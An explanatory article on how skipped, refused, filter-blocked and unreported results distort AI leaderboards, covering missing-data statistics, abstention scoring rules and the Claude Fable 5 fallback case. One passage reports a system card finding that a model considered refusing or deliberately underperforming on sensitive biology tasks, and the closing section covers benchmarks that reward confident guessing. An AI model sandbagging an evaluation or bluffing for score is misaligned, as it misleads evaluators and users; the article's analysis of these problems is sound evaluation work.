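# Comparing AI systems on leaderboards when models skip or withhold answers

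## Why missing results distort a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their results on standard tests, called benchmarks. Each benchmark has a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. The people who run the leaderboard put the results in a score table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then reduce each row to a single number and sort the models by it.

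Most tables of model scores have gaps. A model may decline an item, for example by answering "I don't know", or a safety filter may block the item so that the model returns no answer. A developer may also publish results on some benchmarks but not others, which leaves unreported results, meaning scores absent from the public record whether or not anyone ran the tests. Whoever compiles the ranking must decide how to count each gap, and that decision can change the order of the models.

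In an invented example, model A scores 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on five benchmarks, and its developer publishes every score. Model B scores five points lower on each benchmark, but its developer publishes only the best three results: 85, 75 and 65. A common method, the renormalised average, takes the mean of the published scores, spreading the weight of the missing ones over the rest. It puts B ahead, 75 to 70. Counting the missing scores as zeros restores the right order but puts A 25 points ahead, when the true lead is 5.

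Leaderboards differ in how many results they require from each model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index built from nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each with 25% of the weight. A weighted average needs a result for every evaluation, so someone must decide how to handle a missing one before calculating the score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks and can score models that are missing results. It uses models that took several of the same benchmarks to estimate how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another, and it gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI requires at least four results to score a model, so a model can be ranked with about 90% of its results missing.

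### Gaps inside a benchmark and gaps in a model's row

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes two levels of missing results by counting how many of a benchmark's items have a scored answer from a given model. If only some do, the model's score rests on part of the test. If none do, the model has no score on that benchmark, and any estimate must come from its other results and from other models' results on that benchmark. Two models with partial scores may each have scored answers to half of the items and share none of them, in which case the model with the easier half looks better than it is.

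*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, is missing 232 of the roughly 20,000 texts due from eighteen models, or 1.15%. Two models account for 217 of the missing texts. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat texts, more than a quarter, and has none for six of the 27 chat scenarios. The published scores average only the texts that exist, with no penalty for missing ones. As a check, *SlopBench* also rescored every model on only the scenarios that all eighteen had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and seven models in the middle moved, each within its published range of ranks. The missing texts therefore distorted this ranking only slightly, but the overall rate of 1.15% doesn't show where to look for the distortion.

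### How empty public score tables are

Missing results for whole benchmarks are a much bigger problem. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores from release posts, technical reports, model cards and leaderboards to see whether existing scores can predict missing ones. Their raw table from May 2026 had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, or 59,408 cells. Only 4,493 cells held a score, so coverage, the share of cells with a score, was 7.6%. A major release now comes with results on 40 or more benchmarks, but 40 is only about an eighth of the 316 in the table.

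To get something denser, the two researchers merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, then dropped every model with fewer than 15 results and every benchmark with fewer than eight models. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with coverage of 23.3%. Stricter cut-offs buy density by throwing data away:

| Minimum results per model and models per benchmark | Coverage | Scores left | Benchmarks left | Models left |
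|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (raw table) | 7.6% | 4,493 | 316 | 188 |
| 15 and 8 | 23.3% | 2,604 | 133 | 84 |
| 15 and 12 | 36.7% | 1,811 | 81 | 61 |
| 15 and 16 | 47.6% | 1,337 | 53 | 53 |
| 20 and 12 | 47.8% | 1,353 | 69 | 41 |

No data remain at thresholds of 20 and 16. Requiring complete rows is even more restrictive. The largest complete block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found had seven models for ten benchmarks and six models for thirteen benchmarks.

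The table does not seem to be filling in over time. By late August 2026 it had grown to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The number of scores had nearly doubled, but coverage had fallen to about 4.3% because new benchmarks were being added faster than their scores were filled in. The missing scores are also unevenly distributed. Popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, and developers often report newer models on different sets of benchmarks from older ones.

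### Three kinds of missingness

How much a missing result distorts a ranking depends on why it is missing. The standard classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the data to go missing. Later statisticians settled on three kinds of missing data, which are easiest to tell apart by what the chance of a missing result depends on.

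Results are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a result is missing doesn't depend on any score, recorded or missing. This happens, for example, when a server outage kills a few test runs at random. The ranking becomes less precise, and an outage may help one model by removing its worst benchmark result, but these errors average out over many outages.

Results are confusingly called *missing at random* when the chance that a result is missing varies but the recorded data explain all of the variation. For example, people rarely run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, and the model's release date is public. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that its staff prioritize testing frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is spottier. If size and release date explain all of the variation, then among models that match on both, whether a score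 is missing is unrelated to what it would have been.

A plain average can rank models wrongly even when no one has hidden a result. Suppose an older model scores 80 on an easy old benchmark and would score 20 on a hard new one, but nobody ran it on the new one. A newer model scores 90 and 60. Averaging only the available scores puts the older model first, 80 to 75. The recorded scores are enough to correct the order here, because the newer model leads 90 to 80 on the benchmark they share.

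In the third kind, *missing not at random* (MNAR), the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded data. For example, a developer runs a benchmark, sees a poor result and leaves it out of the release post. Two models with the same date, size and published scores can then differ on the unpublished scores, and comparing the published ones won't reveal the difference.

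Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had used the term inconsistently and not always clearly. The same cause can also produce different kinds of missingness. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds for missing items, and it mentions safety refusals both under "completely at random", alongside slow connections and rate limits, and under "missing not at random" (MNAR). Either can be right, depending on what triggers the refusals. A filter that misfires at random on harmless words does not systematically bias the average, but one that fires mostly on advanced chemistry removes items the model might well have failed.

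### The size of the bias

A short formula gives the systematic error, or bias, of an average taken over reported scores only. Let $s$ be a score and $p$ the chance that it gets reported. Then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\,p)}{\text{mean of } p}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much scores and their chances of being reported rise and fall together. It equals the average of each score times its chance of being reported, minus the mean score times the mean chance. If good and bad results are equally likely to be reported, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

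For example, a large pool of results could have equal numbers at each of five score levels, with better results more likely to be published.

| Score | Chance of being reported | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| **Mean: 70** | **0.64** | **49** |

The covariance is 49 − (70 × 0.64) = 4.2, and dividing it by 0.64 gives a bias of about 6.6 points. Calculating the bias directly gives the same result, since the expected reported score is 49 / 0.64, or about 76.6, and the true mean is 70.

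*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact version of the formula, which replaces each value's chance of being reported with 1 if it was recorded and 0 if it is missing. This version is pure algebra and assumes nothing about why values are missing. Model B from the start of this section published three of its five scores, a share of 0.6. The covariance between its scores and the ones and zeros is 6, and 6 / 0.6 = 10, which is exactly the difference between its published average of 75 and its true average of 65. With chances instead of ones and zeros, the formula is exact only for a large pool. For a single row of five results with the chances in the table, and with each decision to publish independent of the others, the published score would average 77.6 over many repetitions, slightly worse than 76.6.

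The formula assumes the recorded scores are accurate, but they may not be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software used to run a benchmark can shift a score by more than five points, nearly as much as the bias in the example.

Missing results distort a ranking when they raise some models' scores more than others. Model A's developer published every result and gained nothing, while Model B's developer gained ten points by publishing fewer results. A bias that raised every model's score by 6.6 points would not change the order.

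### Why more data does not remove it

The formula does not depend on the number of results. If a hundred times as many results came in under the same reporting habits, the 6.6-point distortion would remain, but the average would look more trustworthy because its random error would shrink to a tenth.

Coverage is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Halving every chance in the table cuts coverage from 64% to 32% but leaves the bias unchanged, because the covariance and the mean both halve. If developers instead keep the original chances but publish every score of 80 rather than nine in ten, coverage rises from 64% to 66%, and the bias rises slightly, to 6.7. The bias falls only when developers publish more results from the neglected end of the range, or when the table is close to complete.

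Meng studied how missing responses affect opinion polls. Data from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and naming any candidate in the survey. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million responses would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar problem in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents missed the official vaccination rate by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 respondents missed it by 14%.

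Meng's result is striking partly because a national electorate is so large, and score tables are tiny by comparison. But the correlation can be far larger in a score table, as in the worked example, where the correlation between a result's score and whether it is made public is about 0.62, more than a hundred times the figure for the election.

### What the observed table cannot settle

Readers can only partly tell from a score table which kind of missingness it has. Suppose ten models have the same score on one benchmark, and six of them also have published scores on a second, averaging 70. The other four might also average 70 if their developers had run the test, or they might have averaged 40 and their developers withheld the results. The true mean on the second benchmark is 70 in the first case and 58 in the second, but the published table is identical in both.

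Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any model in which values are missing not at random can be matched by one in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well. Any statistical model of incomplete data has three parts: how often each pattern of blanks occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones. The data can only be used to test the first two parts, so an analyst can replace the third with one that makes the blanks missing at random without changing the fit. The two models may predict quite different missing scores.

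*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains that a test can refute the assumption that scores are missing "completely at random". If models without a score on one benchmark do markedly worse on the others, the assumption is false. Tests can also refute certain strict versions of "missing at random", but none can confirm it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) faced this problem with the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 181 of 4,576 models had incomplete results. Kearns found no link between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. That seems reasonable for 4% of the rows, but the gaps may still have been related to the missing scores themselves.

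Another approach is to model the decision to report alongside the score. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried this on results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from machine learning papers. The method estimates the correlation between doing better than expected on a benchmark and reporting the result. In eight of thirteen attempts, the estimate went to the extreme of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine the correlation. Among the rest, one pair of image benchmarks gave +0.87, which would mean that authors favour their good results, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean that they favour their weaker ones. The paper presents these figures as a caution, not as estimates. The method needs a variable that affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself, and conference page limits might work. Until someone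 finds such a variable, the paper concludes, leaderboards "inherit an unidentified selection bias".

Gaps that arise during testing are easier to deal with, because the tester can record the reason immediately. *SlopBench* did not do this for its 232 missing texts, but plans to record failed calls in future runs.

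## Recording why each answer is missing

A benchmark score is usually the number of right answers divided by the number of items counted. Whether an unanswered item stays in the denominator should depend on why the answer is missing. Testers can often learn the reason only while the test is running, from an error message, a log entry or the wording of a reply, because a safety block and a dropped connection look the same in a finished score table.

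### Six codes for a missing answer

Six codes cover most of the gaps inside a benchmark.

| Code | What happened | Keep the item in the denominator? | What the score then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | The model said it didn't know, or gave up | Yes | How much of the test the model can answer and is willing to answer |
| Policy refusal | The model itself replied that it would not help | Yes, to rate the product; no, to estimate ability | If kept, what a user gets; if dropped, ability on the items the model accepts |
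| Filter block | A separate safety system stopped the request or the reply | As for a policy refusal | As for a policy refusal |
| Technical failure | An outage, a crash or a dropped connection | No, if reruns also fail; but yes for a missed time limit that is part of the task | Ability on the items that ran |
| Unsupported input | The item includes an image, for example, and the model reads only text | Yes, in a ranking of general ability; no, in a ranking for text work | If kept, range as well as skill; if dropped, skill with text |
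| Defective item | The answer key is wrong or the task is impossible | No, for any model | Ability on the items that work |

The reply alone doesn't always show which code applies. In AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, an AI grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. These grades don't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that refuses to discuss the subject. A scoring rule that doesn't penalize a model for admitting ignorance would therefore not penalize it for refusing either. AA-Briefcase, the company's test of long office projects, handles this better because the model must give a brief reason when it uses the command for abandoning a task.

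Some refusals may not show up as missing answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes tests on a version without the usual training against harmful requests. Even that version tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but a tester will record a deliberately poor answer as an ordinary mistake.

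### Errors, time limits and images

When a request to a model fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times. Staff review every question that fails all 30 attempts, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. But if every available provider of a proprietary model blocks a question, the filter block may count as a wrong answer and lower the model's score, though Artificial Analysis describes the effect as "not material".

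Two evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index are stricter about errors. GDP.pdf asks models about long professional documents. Each model attempts 100 tasks five times, and Artificial Analysis always divides by 500, scoring errors and missing attempts as zero. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office software workflows, also gives errored tasks zero. With a fixed denominator, a model cannot gain from a missing attempt, but any outage that outlasts the retries will lower its score as if it had failed the task.

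Timeouts are harder to classify, because either a slow model or a fault in the test software can cause them. Terminal-Bench 2.1 sets models 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. Software called a harness passes each task to the model and runs its commands. Anthropic found that at one high effort setting, its old harness produced 2.7 times as many timeouts as a rival harness because of how it waited for commands to finish, so Anthropic switched. In a test by the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) found a record number of timeouts when Claude Fable 5 tried to fix 200 real software vulnerabilities. The model produced working code on 59.8% of the tasks, a mid-table result. Someone choosing a coding model would want to know how many of the other tasks failed because the code was wrong and how many timed out.

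Artificial Analysis counts questions in a model's score even if the model can't read part of the input. Its version of HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, has 1,000 questions, of which 272 come with an image. A model that can't read images gets only the words of those 272 questions, and its score is still out of 1,000. If it answers half of the 728 text questions correctly and none of the others, it scores 36.4%. Artificial Analysis's evaluation based on an earlier version of the exam uses only the text questions, so a model with the same skill would score 50% on it. A buyer who needs to process scanned forms should look at the lower figure, while one who works only with text can ignore the image questions.

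### Removing items from the test

Dropping even a few items can matter. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9%, but it had tested the model on 477 of the 500, the tasks it had validated on its own systems. That score is equivalent to about 357.3 solved tasks. If the other 23 count as failures, the result becomes

$$\frac{357.3}{500} \approx 71.5\%$$

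If GPT-5 had solved all 23, its score would be 76.1%. Its true score on the full set must lie between those limits. Leaving the tasks out is fair to GPT-5 if the fault was in OpenAI's systems, but a rival scored on all 500 was tested on a slightly different set. Comparing the two requires recalculating the rival's score on the same 477 tasks.

Defective benchmark items are common enough to affect how models rank. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, test environments that lacked something the task required, and grading that rejected good solutions or relied on a wrong answer. The agent flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a problem serious enough to make them unsolvable. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics benchmarks to 42.2%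 in safety and alignment benchmarks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of the models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

Automated audits also make mistakes. On BixBench, a biology benchmark with a list of known faults, only half of the agent's findings strictly matched a listed fault, rising to 71.4% when partial matches were counted. A tester who removed every flagged task would probably throw out some sound ones. If those were mainly hard tasks, scores would rise because the test had become easier.

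Anthropic used a more mechanical test on ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions and documentation. It removed 34 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of its own hidden tests, and scored its models on the remaining 166. This is a good way to define a defective item because the tested models' answers don't affect which tasks are removed. A rule such as "remove the tasks that most models fail" would remove hard tasks along with broken ones.

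### When nobody records the reason

*SlopBench*, the writing benchmark that averages whatever texts exist, shows how much information a tester loses by not recording why answers are missing. Three models account for all 232 missing texts: Muse Spark 1.1 lacks 140, GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77, and GLM 5.2 lacks 15. Each model was supposed to write ten texts for each of 112 scenarios, which makes 2,016 sets of ten across all the models. Twenty-one of those sets are empty, which accounts for 210 of the missing texts.

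Random dropouts would rarely remove all ten attempts at one scenario and leave the next one complete. A blocked prompt or an interrupted batch could cause this pattern. Of the two, only a blocked prompt would be evidence about the model, but the records don't show which occurred.

*SlopBench* sensibly checked its ranking using only the scenarios that every model completed. This gives every model the same denominator without guessing at the missing texts. However, it discards data from the fifteen models that had no gaps, and it can't show how the other three would have done on the scenarios they missed. *SlopBench* recommends that future runs either collect the same number of texts from every model or include the gaps in the margin of error.

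### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 evaluators encountered a case where one model's missing answer could be replaced by another model's. On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, the public form, adds classifiers, which are programs that check for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI systems. When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

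The response a tester receives depends on how the request reaches the model. According to Anthropic, its apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically and tell the user which model replied. The API, which other software uses to reach the model, blocks the request by default and returns a category of reason, which a tester can record as a code. If developers turn on fallback to another model, the response shows when it happened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done the work.

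The original safeguard on frontier AI development altered the model's capabilities while it was running, instead of passing the request to another model, so there was no missing answer to find. Anthropic had replaced it with a fallback by June 11.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with fallback turned on. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the test questions seem to have set off the filters more often than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis counted the Opus answers toward Fable 5's result and published a blended score of 64.9, which put Fable 5 first, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

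The published figures allow a rough check on how much the fallback helped. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier and larger version of HLE-Diamond, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions for Fable 5. Counting those answers as failures would lower Fable 5's score by at most nine points, to 44%. It would erase the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than three-quarters of those questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 got fewer than half of the whole exam right. Fable 5's lead on that exam probably didn't depend on the fallback.

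The testing company Vals AI also let Opus 4.8 answer when Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals were frequent, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, and mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA's hardest subset it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving the model from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point drop came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

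On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Claude Code sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The evaluators separated the two models' work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. With the fallback tasks included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions. The missing result therefore has nothing to do with how well Fable 5 would have done.

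Anthropic's summary of results has separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and according to a note, Fable 5's scores include the fallback. Only four of the 26 rows have scores in both columns, and in three of them the scores differ by half a point or less. The fourth is Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of attempts. For the biology and health benchmarks, Anthropic reported scores only for Mythos 5, so readers can't see how much the filters lower Fable 5's scores in biology, where they could be expected to trigger most often.

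ProgramBench is the extreme case because the cybersecurity filter blocks its central task, working out what a compiled program does. Anthropic therefore gave no Fable 5 score for it. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%. If the filter blocked every task, counting blocked tasks as failures would give Fable 5 zero, accepting the fallback would give it Opus 4.8's score, and dropping the blocked tasks would leave nothing to average. None of these results would measure Fable 5's ability to rebuild programs.

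### Four ways to score a blocked item

Scores for the next version of the model show how much the choice of rule can matter. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results with the fallback answers accepted, results with them counted as failures, and the number of tasks affected. On SRE Bench, the most affected benchmark, a fallback model assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. Readers can use these figures to calculate the score under a third rule, which excludes the assisted tasks.

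| Rule | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count assisted tasks as failures | 28 of 262 = 10.7% | 211 of 267 = 79.0% |
| Accept the fallback answer | 60 of 262 = 22.9% | 227 of 267 = 85.0% |
| Drop assisted tasks | 28 of 67 = 41.8% | 211 of 244 = 86.5% |

**Scoring a blocked item as zero** suits customers who use the API with its default settings, because they get nothing back when a filter triggers. For them, a model whose answer is blocked is no more useful than one that can't answer. But the score is a poor measure of ability. Fable 5's fall to 94th place on GPQA doesn't mean that 93 models are better at science. The rule also gives no credit for any part of a task that Fable completed before the filter stopped it.

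Dropping blocked items from the score is meant to measure underlying ability, but it works only if those items are about as hard as the rest. LatchBio, a biology data company, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at biology tasks in September 2026 and found that refusals were far from random. The model almost always refused tasks about dangerous pathogens and never refused ones about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. On a benchmark called TxBench-PP, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that the change in ability from Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, would be difficult to measure because the two models had attempted different sets of problems that were not equally hard.

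Agents' Last Exam avoided part of this problem by comparing Fable 5's result on the tasks it had completed alone with other models' results. The comparison is useful for that kind of task but doesn't cover the blocked ones. If we treat every assisted task on SRE Bench as unknown, Fable 5.1's unaided score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. The only way to narrow that range properly is to test the model without its filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Outside evaluators mostly couldn't do this because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

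*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, argues for counting fallback answers in a model's score because "the benchmark is the benchmark". On this view, if the product hands a question to Opus 4.8, the user gets Opus's answer, so that answer should count. This is persuasive for people who use Anthropic's apps, where the switch is automatic, but less so for a leaderboard with a row for each model, because Opus 4.8 earned some of the points in Fable 5's row. Counting these answers also rewards a developer for having a strong backup model. "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8" would be a more accurate label for the row.

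Publishing two scores, as Vals AI does, takes little extra work because both come from the same run. It also keeps a small difference in the overall average from hiding a large difference on one subject. A leaderboard still has to sort by one of the two, and many readers will look only at that one. thezvi also wanted separate scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on every benchmark, along with the percentage of questions that triggered a safeguard. That percentage is useful even without Mythos 5. With two scores and the number of blocked items, a reader can calculate the results under all three rules, as in the table above, and pick the one that fits.

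A ranking of products should include blocked items in the denominator, and whether each is scored as a zero or with a fallback answer should depend on what the intended user would receive. For a ranking of ability, it is best to use a score from the unfiltered model. If only the filtered model is available, comparing models on shared items and reporting the number of blocked items alongside is less misleading than giving a single percentage.

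### Filters change after the test

A product score can go out of date even when the underlying model stays the same. The US government had Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. The model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. When Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, retested it, its score on the software benchmark APEX-SWE had dropped by roughly ten points, to 54.8%. It still ranked first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, and its scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

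In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. June scores that counted those fallbacks as failures may now be much too low.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern outside the biosecurity benchmarks, with more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi. Running every model in the same harness would therefore not remove the problem, because one harness can favour one model and handicap another.

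LatchBio's records also show why it helps to log when a run stops. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter caught the incoming request. On the other benchmarks, most came later, typically after the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words). In 40% of those later refusals, the model had opened a particular type of biological data file, so the file's contents, rather than the question's wording, may have set off the filter. A tester who logged only "refused" could not have noticed this pattern.

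## Scoring declined questions within one benchmark

After separating declined items from blocked and broken ones, a tester has to decide how many points a declined item should earn. If declining earns no more than a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing, but if it earns nearly as much as a correct answer, a model can move up the ranking while answering very few questions.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines 20. Model B answers everything and gets 66 right and 34 wrong. B could be the same model as A with declining switched off, so that it guesses on the 20 questions A declines and gets 6 right and 14 wrong. In that case, choosing between them means deciding whether answers with a 30% chance of being right are worth having.

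### The fixed-penalty rule

A fixed-penalty rule gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts $L$ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. A tester who starts with a threshold $t$ can calculate the deduction as $L = t/(1-t)$.

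| Deduction for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

With a deduction of 1, model A scores 60 − 20 = 40 and model B scores 66 − 34 = 32. With no deduction, B leads 66 to 60. The order flips at a deduction of $L$ = 6/14, or about 0.43, where 60 − 20$L$ equals 66 − 34$L$. The threshold for that deduction is 30%, which is also the rate at which B's extra answers were right.

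Some testers prefer to give credit for declining instead of deducting points for errors. A right answer then earns 1, declining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering earns $p$ on average, so it raises the expected score when $p$ is above $t$. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that this is the fixed-penalty rule on a different scale. Subtracting $t$ from each value and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which is $-L$. A credit of 0.75 for declining is therefore equivalent to a deduction of 3 for an error. With half a point for declining, A scores 70 and B scores 66, which rescale to 40 and 32 again.

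The two versions always rank models the same way on one benchmark, but they can disagree once a leaderboard averages several. Model A leads model B by 8 points with the deduction and by 4 with the credit. If B leads by 6 points on a second benchmark under both versions, A's average is 1 point higher than B's with the deduction and 1 point lower with the credit.

The equivalence also depends on every right answer earning the same amount. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark that asks whether something is visible in a photograph, gives 0.25 for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, for a right answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and states $p$ as its confidence, it earns $p \times p$ on average, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 50%. If it always states full confidence, it earns $p$ on average, and the threshold falls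 to 25%. The questions that count toward the headline score have two possible answers, so guessing at random with full stated confidence earns 0.5 on average, twice the credit for abstaining. However, another part of VB's overall score rewards models for being more confident when they are right, and a model that always states full confidence would do badly on it.

### Penalties in exams and software contests

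Exam boards penalized wrong answers long before AI developers did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests.

The traditional method, called formula scoring, deducts $1/(k-1)$ of a point for a wrong answer to a question with $k$ options. Putting this penalty into the threshold formula gives a threshold of $1/k$, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a student who knows 60 answers and guesses the rest can expect to get 10 of the guesses right and 30 wrong. The expected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number of answers the student knew. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of guessing right and should answer, because the threshold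 is only 25%.

Frederic Lord, a test theorist, defended formula scoring in 1975, arguing that it removes luck from the score if students leave blank only the questions they would otherwise have guessed at random. The psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel objected in 1993 that a student who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by leaving a blank. Students who leave blanks out of caution, or because they misjudge what they know, lose marks. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count only right answers. Their objection matters less for AI models than for students, because a user who relies on a model's answers needs it to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

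Formula scoring also helps little with open questions, where models invent answers most freely. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so to correct for luck the formula would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong one. Any larger deduction has to be justified by the harm a false answer does.

SV-COMP, an annual contest for programs that check other software for faults, has much harsher penalties. Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, gives the points:

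| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "False" (the program violates the required property) | +1 | −16 |
| "True" (the program satisfies it) | +2 | −32 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

These points still seem to be current. The SV-COMP results page for 2026 refers readers to the 2024 report for the scoring, and UNSW's 2026 course slides, *COMP6131 Software Security Analysis*, give the same numbers.

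A "false" verdict gains 1 point if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected score is $p - 16(1-p)$, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds 16/17, or about 94%. A "true" verdict has twice the reward and twice the deduction, so it counts twice as much in the total but has the same threshold. A right verdict earns points only if a separate program confirms the evidence for it, so a tool that is 95% sure but often can't supply that evidence should still report "unknown".

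### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a fixed-penalty rule with $L$ = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. One of the plausible answers is right, so at least one must have some chance of earning the point, and declining has none. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, each of which would score 0 under this rule, the same as declining.

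The researchers argue that this is a large part of why models still state falsehoods with confidence, known as hallucination. Developers choose training data, model designs and algorithms partly by benchmark score, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance appears to make the model worse. The proof covers only scores, so the argument about model behaviour also depends on developers following those scores closely.

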